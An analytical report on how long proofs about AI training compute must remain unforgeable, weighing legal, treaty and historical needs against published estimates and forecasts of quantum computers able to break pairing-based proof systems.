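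A proof must stay unforgeable for longer than the legal period for bringing a case, because that period starts after the proof is made and the case itself takes time. If a developer makes its proof in January 2027 and releases the model in January 2028, a ten-year period starting at release ends in January 2038. If someone brings a case in the final month and the courts take four years to decide it, the judges may be examining the proof in early 2042, when it is 15 years old.

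A developer can keep the documentation for ten years without keeping the witness, because the documentation describes the training data and the compute but doesn't include the data itself or the log of every step. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that operators might store sensitive data for only a few days when inspectors find no discrepancies, since medical records or state secrets could leak. Cost is a minor concern, as the paper estimates that storing the data users send to a large model adds around 0.01% to the cost of processing it. A developer could follow the paper's suggestion, obey every retention law and still have only the old proof left when the dispute begins.

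Commitments may need to last longer than the proofs made about them. Balan and colleagues describe how a developer that has committed to its training data could answer a later audit request by privately computing some function of the data, then publishing the result with a new proof. A regulator in 2035 might ask whether the 2027 data included a certain set of biological sequences, a question nobody thought of in 2027. The new proof would mean little unless the 2027 commitment still bound the developer to the original data.

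### Historical baselines

Some agreements require a full account of the past. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997 and has no end date. Each member must declare whether it has had a chemical weapons production facility at any time since 1 January 1946, so the first declarations reached back 51 years. An AI treaty signed in the 2040s could require each state to list all its large training runs. Proofs from the 2020s would then be among the few pieces of evidence outsiders could check.

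Nuclear inspectors have had to reconstruct this kind of history in several countries, including South Africa and Iran. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material that autumn. In March 1993 its president, F. W. de Klerk, revealed that it had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining. Inspectors used old operating records from the country's pilot enrichment plant to check whether the declared amount of highly enriched uranium matched what the plant could have produced since the late 1970s. In September 1993 the IAEA reported that the figures were consistent. South Africa had destroyed many documents about the weapons, so the answer depended heavily on routine logs, up to 15 years old, that happened to survive.

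The dispute over Iran has lasted longer. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated set of activities relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, and the agency's board closed the matter two weeks later. But Israel obtained an archive of Iranian documents in 2018, and inspectors later found uranium particles at sites Iran had never declared. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that several of these sites had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations the following month, more than 20 years after much of the activity took place.

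The uranium particles were physical evidence that inspectors could analyse without any cooperation from the people who kept the records. A training run, by contrast, leaves weights, which the developer can delete, and an electricity bill, which doesn't show which computation was run. Inspectors of past training runs would therefore depend more on records than nuclear inspectors do, and would have more reason to worry about forged ones.

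A baseline can also concern a single model. California's threshold applies to the combined compute of the original training run and any later modifications by the developer. Suppose the developer trains the model from the running example with another 9.5 × 10^25 operations. The total is then 1.04 × 10^26, which exceeds the 10^26 threshold only because the 2027 run is included.

In Europe, the compute claimed for a training run can also affect another company's duties. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties for the new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original run of our model used 9 × 10^24 operations, as claimed, the threshold is 3 × 10^24, and a firm that modifies the model in 2035 with 4 × 10^24 operations exceeds it. If the original run actually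 used 1.32 × 10^25, the threshold is 4.4 × 10^24 and the firm would not have those duties. The firm would therefore benefit from evidence that the developer understated the original compute, so the 2027 proof must stay unforgeable for as long as anyone builds on the model.

### Whether anyone will care about old totals

People in the 2040s may seem unlikely to argue about 10^25 operations, because better algorithms steadily weaken the link between training compute and what a model can do. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, after ten years a developer needs only 10^25 / 3^10, or about 1.7 × 10^20, operations to match what 10^25 achieves today. One NVIDIA H100, a chip from 2022, could do that in about five days at a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Learning whether one company had used 9 × 10^24 or 1.32 × 10^25 operations in 2027 would not help a regulator in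 2037 stop people from building models of that strength.

Assuming that efficiency will triple every year for ten years is an extrapolation, and the gains may not carry over fully to very small runs. But the argument holds even at a much slower rate. If efficiency only doubles each year, an equivalent run after ten years would take about 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the original.

If a claim about a training run matters only as evidence of danger, its proof probably needs to stay unforgeable for a few years, because compute thresholds go out of date. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, states probably cannot enforce a fixed compute limit indefinitely, but verification could help them oversee the newest capabilities until society has prepared defences. The paper defines large-scale computing as the use of thousands of high-end chips, a standard that rises as chips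 improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that dangerous training runs will need less and less compute. The AI Act also provides for the Commission to adjust its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

But people also use compute totals for purposes that have little to do with current danger. A court deciding whether a developer broke the law in 2027 applies the limit in force then. Under the AI Act, fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and algorithmic progress does not reduce them.

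Past violations also affect whether states trust each other. The basic technology of the atomic bomb was almost 60 years old by 2003, but the IAEA still investigated Iran's early work because it needed to know whether undeclared material still existed and whether Iran's declarations were complete. If rivals discover that a state hid a large training run in 2027, they will wonder what else it hid, even if a student could repeat the run by then.

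Future agreements could also give old compute totals new importance. In climate policy, for example, the EU's 2030 target is a 55% cut from its 1990 emissions, so the 1990 figure still matters 40 years later. If states agreed to limit AI compute in proportion to past use, every state would want its past use to look large. A proof that a run stayed below 10^25 operations would be useless in that dispute, and a forger would want to fake proofs that runs were larger than they were.

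Algorithmic progress is therefore a strong argument against designing rules that depend on old totals, but people may still design them, possibly long after the developer has chosen its proof system.

### Writing the required life down

Scaramuzza and colleagues have built this question into a procedure for auditing AI systems. Before an audit, a software architect chooses a proof system by five criteria: whether it needs a trusted setup, whether it resists quantum attacks, whether the proof is a single self-contained message, whether the system accepts computations in a standard format, and whether its proofs are succinct. The architect then writes a short specification that states the audit's purpose and the system chosen, marks each criterion with a tick or cross, and includes a paragraph justifying every cross.

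The specification should survive an auditor's review "even decades later", when somebody may need to reassess the system's quantum security. That is a good reason to write it, but it preserves only the reasoning behind the architect's choice. After the break date, an auditor could still learn why the architect accepted the proof, but could no longer rely on the proof as evidence.

In their worked example, a bank wants to prove that its credit-risk scores come from an approved model. The architect selects ezkl, the KZG-based tool, and marks it as not quantum-secure. The justification is that the audit answers a single regulatory inquiry and the proof will matter for only 5 to 10 years, while current projections put a quantum computer that could break it further away than that. If that judgement changes, the bank can run the audit again with a STARK.

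This seems reasonable for a bank's scores but less so for a training run, because 5 to 10 years is shorter than the AI Act's retention period, the time before release and the length of a lawsuit combined. Repeating the audit is also harder for a developer, which may need all the data and every step to prove its training again, while the bank needs to keep a model and some approved inputs.

The example also shows that an audit can shorten a proof's required life. The auditor combines the proof with other checks before issuing a compliance certificate, and after that most people can rely on the certificate instead of the proof. The specification would be more useful if it also stated who may still need the proof, and until when. Possible answers for the four purposes follow, with historical baselines divided into past runs and model ancestry. The ranges are estimates, since no law or treaty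 yet sets a required life for proofs about training.

| Claim | Required life | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One-off permission | Weeks to months | Workload approvals and chip licences in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*; two-week notification under the AI Act |
| Periodic declaration that stands alone | 1–2 years, or about 15 if parties can reopen it while a treaty lasts | Reporting cycle and investigations in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*; terms of START I and New START |
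| Legal record | 10–15 years, and 25 or more in rare cases | Articles 18 and 54 of the AI Act, plus time before release and in court; EU product liability directive |
| Historical baseline: all past runs | 20–50 years, with no fixed end | IAEA findings on Iran; declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Historical baseline: ancestry of a model | As long as anyone uses or builds on the model | California's cumulative threshold; the Commission's one-third guideline |

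## The quantum computer needed to forge a pairing-based proof

Requiring proofs to stay unforgeable for 15 or 50 years is only a problem if somebody builds a quantum computer within that time that can recover a setup's trapdoor. Forecasting when that could happen requires an estimate of how large and reliable the computer must be. Most published estimates are for secp256k1, the curve behind Bitcoin's signatures, so they need some adjustment before they apply to pairing-based proofs.

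### Physical qubits, logical qubits and Toffoli gates

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. It can be in a combination of 0 and 1, called a superposition, and a register of qubits can hold a superposition of a vast number of values. Measuring the register gives only one of these values, so a quantum algorithm has to make the useful ones likely before the measurement.

*Physical qubits* are pieces of hardware, such as superconducting circuits, single atoms or trapped ions. They are unreliable, and most estimates assume about one operation in 1,000 goes wrong. Error correction combines many physical qubits into one *logical qubit* and keeps checking them against each other, so the machine can find and repair faults before they build up. The most common method, the surface code, works on a flat chip where each physical qubit connects only to its four nearest neighbours. A number called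 the code distance, d, grows with the reliability the computation needs. One logical qubit takes about 2d² physical qubits, according to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026), which is about 450 at d = 15.

The *Toffoli gate* flips one bit if two other bits are both 1. Circuits for addition and multiplication need large numbers of these gates. They are resource-intensive because the surface code cannot perform them directly, so the machine has to prepare special "magic states" and use some up for each gate. Researchers therefore describe an attack by how many logical qubits it uses and how many Toffoli gates it performs.

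Multiplying the number of logical qubits by the number of Toffoli gates gives a rough measure of how reliable the machine must be. An attack with 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates has about 10^11 opportunities for a logical error, and a single one can spoil the result. The error rate per logical qubit per gate must therefore be well below 1 in 100 billion, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the underlying hardware.

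### Finding the trapdoor in 28 additions

In the toy group with 101 points and the secret τ = 7, the setup publishes G and 7G. Any two numbers u and v give a point uG + v(7G). The pairs (10, 0), (3, 1) and (97, 2) all give 10G, because multipliers wrap round at 101. From one pair to the next, v rises by 1 and u falls by 7, so the pattern of matching pairs reveals τ.

Shor's algorithm prepares a superposition of all values of u and v, computes the point for all of them together, and applies a Fourier transform, an operation that brings out repeating patterns. Measuring u and v then gives two numbers whose ratio is τ, such as 20 and 39 in the toy group (20 × 7 = 140, which wraps round to 39). An ordinary computer divides them to find τ. One run succeeds more than half the time, according to *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026).

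Almost all the work goes into computing the point. On a 256-bit curve, u and v have 512 bits between them, and the simplest circuit would perform one point addition per bit. Recent designs process 16 bits at a time, which takes 32 additions. For each group of 16 bits, an ordinary computer prepares a table of 65,536 points in advance, and the quantum circuit looks up the right point and adds it. A direct lookup can replace the first addition, and extra work on an ordinary computer afterwards can replace the last three, which leaves 28.

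Adding two points means finding the slope of the line through them, and the division in that step takes the most resources. Schrottenloher's circuit divides with a version of Euclid's algorithm for greatest common divisors. A quantum circuit has to be reversible, so it cannot simply discard the algorithm's intermediate steps. Recording them takes about 2.1 qubits for each bit of the curve's prime, and two working numbers take another 2. With some overhead, Schrottenloher's circuit needs about 4.4 logical qubits per bit, and the circuit by Babbush and colleagues needs about 4.5. In the version of Schrottenloher's circuit that needs the fewest qubits, each point addition uses about 2.4 million Toffoli gates plus 0.2 million for table lookups, so 28 additions use about 72 million.

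### How far the estimates have fallen

In 2017, Roetteler and colleagues estimated that attacking a 256-bit curve would take 2,330 logical qubits. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026), a version of the attack written for proof-checking software, gives 126 billion Toffoli gates for a construction of this size. *Quantum Horizon* (Gershteyn and Alber, 2026), an assessment of the quantum threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, gives 230 billion for the 2017 estimate. By 2023, Litinski had reduced the count to about 200 million.

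Estimates of the number of physical qubits needed also fell. Gershteyn and Alber cite Webber and colleagues' 2022 estimate of 317 million for a one-hour attack. Litinski's design would need about 9 million on photonic hardware.

In March 2026 Babbush and colleagues published two designs for secp256k1. One uses at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. They calculate that either would run on fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits, which is about 400 physical qubits per logical qubit in the smaller design. Their estimate assumes an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a flat chip with four connections per qubit, and control electronics that react within 10 microseconds. At 15 microseconds per Toffoli gate, the two designs would take 23 and 18 minutes, respectively.

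Babbush and colleagues kept their circuits secret, but in June Schrottenloher published open circuits that use about 1.5% more qubits and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates, so readers no longer have to take the gate counts on trust. The open circuits support the logical estimate, but the physical qubit count still depends on the hardware assumptions.

Newer error-correcting codes can greatly reduce the number of physical qubits needed by packing logical qubits more densely, but they require connections between distant physical qubits. Babbush and colleagues say one such design could reduce the attack's requirement to about 100,000 superconducting qubits. That design needs seven connections per qubit, some of them long-range, which nobody has yet demonstrated in a superconducting device.

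Atoms held in place by lasers can be moved next to each other, which makes it easier to connect distant ones. A Caltech estimate from March 2026 uses this advantage. As *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) reports it, as few as 10,000 atoms could solve the problem on P-256, another 256-bit curve, and about 26,000 could do it within days. The 10,000-atom machine would take longer because it could do less of the work in parallel.

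In September, Häner, Tripier and colleagues described an attack that would take 26 days to run on a trapped-ion machine with 20,000 physical qubits. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses this design as its baseline and lists it as needing 1,457 logical qubits and 39.3 million Toffoli gates.

Guang and colleagues tried to make each run of the quantum computer as small as possible. Their best design, from November 2026, splits the attack into 102 runs, each with 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates. Measured as qubits times gates, the largest run is 3.87 times smaller than the baseline's, which relaxes the error budget nearly fourfold. This probably saves only a modest amount of hardware, because a slightly larger code distance reduces errors sharply. The total work is 8.79 times larger than the baseline's, even though the baseline total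 allows for three attempts.

They also prove that splitting the computation into runs planned in advance can shrink the largest run by at most a factor of 1.86, given ten times the baseline's total work and the same arithmetic. The rest of their gain comes from more efficient additions.

| Estimate for a 256-bit curve | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Physical qubits and running time |
|---|---|---|---|
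| Roetteler and colleagues, 2017 | 2,330 | over 100 billion | not given |
| Litinski, 2023 | over 2,200 | about 200 million | about 9 million (photonic) |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer qubits | up to 1,200 | up to 90 million | under 500,000 (superconducting), 23 minutes |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer gates | up to 1,450 | up to 70 million | under 500,000 (superconducting), 18 minutes |
| Caltech, March 2026 | not given | not given | from 10,000 (atoms); days with about 26,000 |
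| Häner and colleagues, September 2026 | 1,457 | 39.3 million | 20,000 (trapped ions), 26 days |
| Guang and colleagues | 1,246 | 11.9 million in each of 102 runs | not given |

Some designs do well on one measure and poorly on another. The attack in *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) needs only 835 logical qubits, by Guang and colleagues' count, but about 2 billion Toffoli gates. The attack in *Resource analysis of Shor's elliptic curve algorithm with an improved quantum adder* (Gu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) needs 4,352 logical qubits and 1.33 billion gates, but it performs so many gates in parallel that the computation is only about 11 million steps long. A record-low qubit count may therefore not make the machine any easier to build.

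The estimates will probably keep falling. *ECDSA.Fail* describes an open competition in which more than 100 participants used AI agents to design point additions that need fewer quantum resources. By 12 November 2026, according to Guang and colleagues, the leading entry needed 1,227 qubits and an average of about 723,000 Toffoli gates per addition, less than a third of the 2.4 million in Schrottenloher's smallest circuit. The comparison is approximate because such counts follow different accounting conventions, as Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026) warn in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*.

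### From Bitcoin's curve to the curves used in proofs

Pairings are impractical on secp256k1, so pairing-based proof systems use other curves. The most common are BN254, which Ethereum calls alt_bn128, and BLS12-381. Babbush and colleagues made no rigorous estimate for either, but they expect an attack on BN254 to need moderately more resources than one on secp256k1, and an attack on BLS12-381 to need a somewhat larger machine. Rough numerical estimates are possible, but they are extrapolations that aren't based on a circuit.

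The calculation depends on two sizes. The *field* is the set of numbers that point coordinates come from, and its size determines how much computation each point addition takes. The *group order* is the number of points the proof system uses, and it determines how many additions the attack needs.

The field size and group order are both 256 bits for secp256k1 and both 254 bits for BN254. BLS12-381 has a 381-bit field but a group order of only 255 bits, because its designers had to defend against two attacks by ordinary computers. In the first, an attacker searches for the discrete logarithm on the curve, and a group order of about 255 bits is enough to make that infeasible. In the second, the attacker uses the pairing to move the problem into a much larger number system, built from twelve copies of the field, where faster methods exist. The larger field makes those methods infeasible too.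 As a result, the curve has about 2^381 points, and proofs use a subgroup of about 2^255 of them.

A quantum attacker therefore needs the same 28 additions for BLS12-381 as for secp256k1, but each addition uses longer numbers. At 4.5 logical qubits per bit of the field, the attack takes about 1,715 logical qubits. The same rule gives about 1,140 for BN254, so attacking it takes practically the same machine as attacking secp256k1.

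The gate count must be corrected for both the form and the length of the prime. The prime used by secp256k1 lies just below 2^256, which makes remainders unusually easy to compute, and the pairing curves lack this shortcut. For arbitrary 256-bit primes, Schrottenloher counts about 3.6 million Toffoli gates per addition instead of 2.4 million. The number of gates also grows with roughly the square of the prime's length in bits, and (381/256)² is about 2.2. For BLS12-381 this gives 3.6 × 2.2 ≈ 8 million gates per addition, plus 0.2 million per addition for lookups, or about 230 million for 28 additions.

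Gate counts from Gu and colleagues provide a check on the factor of 2.2. Their count rises 3.2 times when they move from a 256-bit to a 384-bit curve. The larger curve's group order has 1.5 times as many bits, so the algorithm needs about 1.5 times as many point additions. Each addition therefore takes about 2.1 times as many gates.

| Curve | Field | Group order | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Time at 15 microseconds per gate |
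|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| secp256k1 (published bounds) | 256 bits | 256 bits | 1,200 | 90 million | 23 minutes |
| BN254 (extrapolated) | 254 bits | 254 bits | about 1,140 | about 105 million | about 26 minutes |
| BLS12-381 (extrapolated) | 381 bits | 255 bits | about 1,715 | about 230 million | about 1 hour |

If the ratio of physical to logical qubits stayed the same, the attack on BLS12-381 would take around 700,000 superconducting qubits. An actual circuit might need fewer or more, but the larger field is unlikely to delay the attack by much. Babbush and colleagues expect the first cryptographically relevant quantum computers to be able to break BLS12-381.

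Recent reductions in the resources needed to attack secp256k1 should carry over at least in part to BN254 and BLS12-381. Most of the reduction in Guang and colleagues' additions comes from a circuit from the *ECDSA.Fail* competition, which its designers optimised for secp256k1 and would have to adapt to other primes. A further reduction of a few percent comes from six symmetries of secp256k1, which exist because its equation has the form y² = x³ + a constant. BN254 and BLS12-381 have the same symmetries because their equations have the same form.

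### Why a slow machine is enough

Most of the discussion about cryptocurrencies concerns speed. Superconducting and photonic machines would run operations 100 to 1,000 times faster than machines that use atoms or trapped ions. A thief has about ten minutes on average to redirect a Bitcoin payment before the network records it, so Babbush and colleagues expect that only the faster machines could do it.

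A forger of proofs has no such deadline, because the setup's parameters stay fixed. A Groth16 setup contains several secret numbers, so forging proofs might take a few runs of the quantum computer instead of one, but the forger can do them one after another.

A forger with no deadline also needs less hardware. Babbush and colleagues calculate that a fast machine would need about 25,000 physical qubits to produce magic states quickly enough for a nine-minute attack. A machine whose error-correction cycle is 100 times slower would need 2.5 million to produce them at the same rate. If the attack can take 100 times longer, about 15 hours, the slower machine also needs only 25,000.

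The trapped-ion design of Häner and colleagues is too slow to steal a payment in transit but fast enough to forge a proof. Their estimate of 26 days is for secp256k1. Multiplying by 1.5 for the less convenient prime and by 2.2 for the larger field gives about three months for BLS12-381, on a machine with more qubits. This is very rough, but even a much longer time would hardly matter. If a tribunal in 2045 is due to examine a proof from 2027, someone who wants to forge a rival proof can start a year before the hearing.

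A failed attempt also matters little to a forger, who can run the computation again next month, whereas a payment thief whose run fails loses the chance to steal the payment. The Häner design succeeds about 86% of the time, by its designers' heuristic estimate.

An attacker willing to wait could even use the design of Guang and colleagues on slow hardware. If running time scales with the number of Toffoli gates, each of the design's 102 runs would take about eight days on the trapped-ion machine, and doing them one after another would take more than two years. But the runs are independent, so several machines could share them, and a hardware failure would spoil only one run.

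For the same reason, longer keys are a poor defence for proofs. Babbush and colleagues estimate that breaking a 1,024-bit curve would need almost 5,000 logical qubits and 64 times the running time. The longer key might protect a payment for a while, but the attack would still take only about a day (64 times 23 minutes).

### What existed in 2026

No machine of this kind exists. As of June 2026, Gershteyn and Alber put the largest devices at 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits. They name IBM's superconducting chip Condor, with 1,121 qubits, and Atom Computing's array of 1,180 atoms. Żarski and colleagues, whose evidence runs to the end of September, give a looser range of hundreds to a few thousand qubits.

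The size of the gap depends on which estimate is used. Gershteyn and Alber put it at 400 to 500 times, based on the 500,000 superconducting qubits of Babbush and colleagues, which they call the most aggressive estimate of 2026. The Caltech estimate of 10,000 atoms was already public by then and is far lower. Reaching it would take less than nine times as many atoms as the existing 1,180-atom array has, or 22 times as many for the version that finishes within days. But the array would also have to run error correction continuously for days while performing tens of millions of Toffoli gates, so the atom count alone greatly understates the remaining gap.

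The error rates of physical qubits are less of an obstacle. Babbush and colleagues chose an error rate of 1 in 1,000 because it matches experimental results from Google's processors. Google's 105-qubit chip Willow has also passed the threshold for error correction, which means that adding physical qubits makes a logical qubit more reliable.

Gershteyn and Alber list 48 logical qubits on Quantinuum's trapped-ion computer Helios and up to 96 in a system from Harvard, MIT and the company QuEra. Those 96 are nearly a tenth of the 1,200 logical qubits required, but they are probably much less protected against errors than the attack needs. If no machine has more than about 1,200 physical qubits, they had at most a dozen or so physical qubits each. In the surface code, that allows a code distance of 2 or 3, enough to detect or repair a single fault. The superconducting attack needs about 400 physical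 qubits per logical qubit because its error rate must stay below 1 in 100 billion. Denser codes need far fewer, but Żarski and colleagues say that scaling them up to large machines remains difficult.

Babbush and colleagues argue that counting qubits is a bad way to track progress, because progress comes in jumps when engineers solve a scaling problem. They apply the same argument to a proposed series of public challenges that starts with 6-bit curves and works up to 256 bits. If a team solves its scaling problems before it can break a 32-bit curve, it may be able to break the 256-bit curve soon afterwards. They also expect developers to publish less as they get closer to breaking 256-bit curves, so outsiders may have little warning before somebody can compute a trapdoor.

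## Forecasts of when such a computer will exist

A year such as 2029 or 2035 in writing about quantum computers may come from an expert's probability estimate, a company's product plan, or a trend line that reaches the attack's requirements in that year. It may also be a deadline, which an organisation sets early so that it finishes replacing its cryptography before the danger is serious. A deadline is easy to confuse with a forecast, but someone can set one for 2029 and still think a machine in 2029 unlikely. For example, APNIC's *Don’t throw the (cryptographic) baby out with the bathwater* (2026), a post from the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, mentions in neighbouring sentences a widespread assumption that a CRQC would exist by 2035 and Google's wish to finish the switch sooner.

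### What the experts answered

The longest-running expert survey comes from the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, which has published it since 2019 with the security company evolutionQ. The newest edition, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, came out in March 2026 and is based on answers from 26 experts. Mosca and Piani ask the same question every year: how likely is it that, within the next 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years, somebody will build a quantum computer able to factor a 2048-bit number in less than 24 hours? Such a machine would break RSA-2048, a widely used cryptosystem that is also vulnerable to Shor's algorithm.

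Respondents choose one of seven ranges, from "extremely unlikely" (below 1%) to "extremely likely" (above 99%). The middle range is wide, from 30% to 70%. Mosca and Piani calculate a low average, using the bottom of each chosen range, and a high average, using the top. An answer of "likely", for example, counts as 70% in the low average and 95% in the high one.

| Horizon | Edition | Low and high average | Individual answers |
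|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2024 | about 5% and 14% | 29 of 32 below 30% |
| 10 years | 2025 | 28% and 49% | 13 of 26 at about 50% or more |
| 15 years | 2025 | 51% and 70% | 18 of 26 at about 50% or more |
| 20 years | 2024 | 60% and 82% | 19 of 32 above 70% |
| 30 years | 2024 | roughly 75% and 90% | 28 of 32 at 70% or more |

The 2024 rows draw on the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*. The low average at 5 years and both averages at 30 years were calculated from its response counts. In the 2025 edition, 92% of respondents put the chance within 20 years at about 50% or more, so its 20-year averages are probably higher than those in the table.

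Between the two editions the high ten-year average jumped from 34% to 49%. Ivezic (2026), in a commentary also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, doubts how much this means, because the pool has shrunk from 37 experts in 2023 to 26 and a few changed answers can move the average. They can, though one respondent who moves from "unlikely" to the middle range raises the high average by only about 1.5 percentage points, so the whole jump would take about ten such moves. A different mix of respondents could also produce it, which is quite possible in a group this small. Opinion doesn't always move towards earlier dates either. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 thought a machine by the mid-2030s less likely than those in 2019–2021 did.

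The survey question describes a more powerful computer than a forger of pairing-based proofs would need. Ivezic estimates that breaking a 256-bit curve takes roughly half as many physical qubits as breaking RSA-2048, and Shaw, in *Q-Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface*, calls the field's long focus on RSA "materially misguided" because elliptic curves may be broken much earlier. A forger can also let the attack run for much longer than 24 hours. The survey closed before the lower attack estimates of early 2026 appeared, and nobody from China took part. All of this suggests that these proofs could become forgeable earlier than the survey implies.

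The answers may also be too early. People who have built careers on quantum computing may be optimistic about it, and Mosca is the chief executive of evolutionQ, which sells protection against quantum attacks. It is hard to say how large either effect is.

### Company roadmaps

The companies' plans are more optimistic than the survey. S&P Global (2026) reports that hardware vendors aim to build early fault-tolerant machines by the turn of the decade. Such a machine can correct its own errors but may be far too small to attack a curve.

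In its roadmap of June 2025, IBM plans a machine called Starling for 2029, with 200 logical qubits that can run 100 million gates, and a successor called Blue Jay for 2033 or later, with 2,000 logical qubits and a billion gates. Starling would have only a sixth of the 1,200 logical qubits in the smaller design of Babbush and colleagues, so it could not forge a Groth16 proof. Blue Jay probably could, since it would exceed even the rough requirement for BLS12-381. Several other companies expect to reach the size needed for attacks before 2030, according to *The Quantum Threat to Blockchains*, a report by Project Eleven, which works on quantum security for digital assets.

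Companies have a mixed record of meeting earlier targets. In 2020 IBM promised chips with 127, 433 and 1,121 qubits for 2021, 2022 and 2023, and delivered all three on time. Rigetti, a smaller American company, announced in August 2018 that it would have a 128-qubit machine within a year, but more than three years later its largest had 80. IBM's success is weak evidence that it will meet its 2033 target, because the earlier targets counted only physical qubits and no company has delivered a machine with a thousand logical qubits. Project Eleven notes that the physical qubit counts on IBM's roadmap fall after 2024 because the company now prioritizes lower error rates.

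Companies also use roadmaps to raise money. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson divides the industry into firms trying to solve the real technical problems and firms that mainly sell a story to small investors and governments, and he sees almost no overlap. But in *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* (December 2025), he also says that year's experimental results made him take the plans of Google, Quantinuum, QuEra and PsiQuantum for 2028 or 2029 more seriously.

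### Extrapolated trends

Project Eleven also built its own model, which starts from 3,000 physical qubits in 2026 and assumes the number grows at a fixed yearly rate. If it triples each year, the machine arrives in 2030 with about 240,000 qubits. If it doubles, the machine arrives in 2033, and if it grows by 50%, in 2042 with nearly 2 million qubits. The model also includes smaller yearly gains in qubit quality, error correction and control, but the number and quality of the qubits matter most.

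The starting qubit count is debatable. Gershteyn and Alber put the largest devices of 2026 at only 1,000 to 1,200 qubits. If counts double every year, that lower starting count alone delays the forecast date by about 16 months. Their own hardware model gives a much later central date, near 2052. They assume that qubit counts double every 1 to 2.5 years and that the number of qubits an attack requires halves every 4 to 20 years. They then add a delay of 2 to 12 years between having enough physical qubits and running them as one fault-tolerant computer.

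Gershteyn and Alber combine this model with the expert surveys, weighting them equally, and get about a one-in-six chance of a CRQC by 2035, 30% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The combined distribution peaks around 2038–2040 because of the surveys and again in the 2050s because of the hardware model. Giving the surveys a quarter of the weight lowers the chance by 2035 to 8%, while giving them three quarters raises it to 24%. The hardware model alone therefore gives almost no chance by 2035, and nearly all of the one-in-six chance comes from the surveys.

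That near-zero figure depends heavily on how many qubits the attack needs. Going from 1,200 qubits to 500,000 takes almost nine doublings, or close to nine years at the fastest rate, before adding the delay. The Caltech estimate of 10,000 atoms is only about three doublings from the existing 1,180-atom array. Under the same assumptions about growth and delay, the machine would arrive in 5 to 20 years, between 2031 and 2046. An attack on BLS12-381 would need somewhat more atoms, but the example shows that one paper can move a trend forecast by a decade or more.

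An older forecast, made by Jaime Sevilla and Jess Riedel in 2020, had the same weakness. They extrapolated the progress of superconducting machines and gave less than a 5% chance that one could factor RSA-2048 before 2039. The best estimate then was that the attack would need 20 million physical qubits. By May 2025, the estimate was below one million.

### The case for taking 2029 seriously

In *Quantum fault-tolerance milestones dropping like atoms* (2024), Aaronson expected useful fault-tolerant machines within a decade if progress continued at the same pace. In *Will you heed my warnings NOW?* (April 2026), he reported that some of the most reputable people in quantum hardware and error correction now tell him a machine able to break deployed cryptography should be possible by around 2029. He trusts their judgement on this more than his own and adds that he is "not a timing guy", but he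 does not name them or give a probability.

A better reason to expect rapid progress is that, with error correction, a moderate improvement in physical qubits can make logical qubits far more reliable. Once physical qubits are good enough, each increase in code distance divides the logical error rate by some factor. On Google's Willow chip, going from distance 5 to distance 7 roughly halved the error rate, to about 1 in 1,000 per round of correction. At that rate, reaching 1 in a trillion would take about 30 more such increases. If better physical qubits made each increase cut the error rate tenfold, nine would be enough.

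Gidney, a Google researcher behind several of the leading attack estimates, expects the best achievable qubit quality to rise drastically within a few years (*Quantum Error Correction goes FOOM*, 2025). In a comment on Aaronson's December post, Gidney gives a more than 90% chance that at least one group will reach an error rate of 1 in a trillion per basic logical operation before 2030. That is better than the 1 in 100 billion that the superconducting attack needs. But a group could reach the lower rate with a handful of logical qubits, while the attack needs more than a thousand, plus a steady supply of magic states.

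Valsorda (2026), in *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, argues that people can act on the 2029 date without believing it. Valsorda maintains cryptographic software that many people depend on, and says he can't judge the physics. He thinks that, given what several credible experts are saying, a non-expert can't be more than 99% sure that no such machine will exist in 2030. A risk of a few per cent is far above what cryptographers normally tolerate.

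This argument is about risk, so it holds even if the most likely date is decades away. It applies only partly to proofs about training, because Valsorda is thinking of live systems that take years to replace and would fail all at once. A regulator who accepts a pairing-based proof in 2027 loses nothing in 2030 if the proof has already served its purpose, and may be able to protect it in other ways if it hasn't.

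### The sceptical case

Sceptics point out that quantum computers have factored almost nothing, and a satirical 2025 paper matched the published records with an old home computer, an abacus and a dog. Nobody has yet factored even 15 on fully error-corrected qubits with a circuit that would also work for large numbers. Claims to have factored larger numbers have generally relied on circuits that the experimenters simplified using knowledge of the answer, or on numbers whose special form makes them easy to factor.

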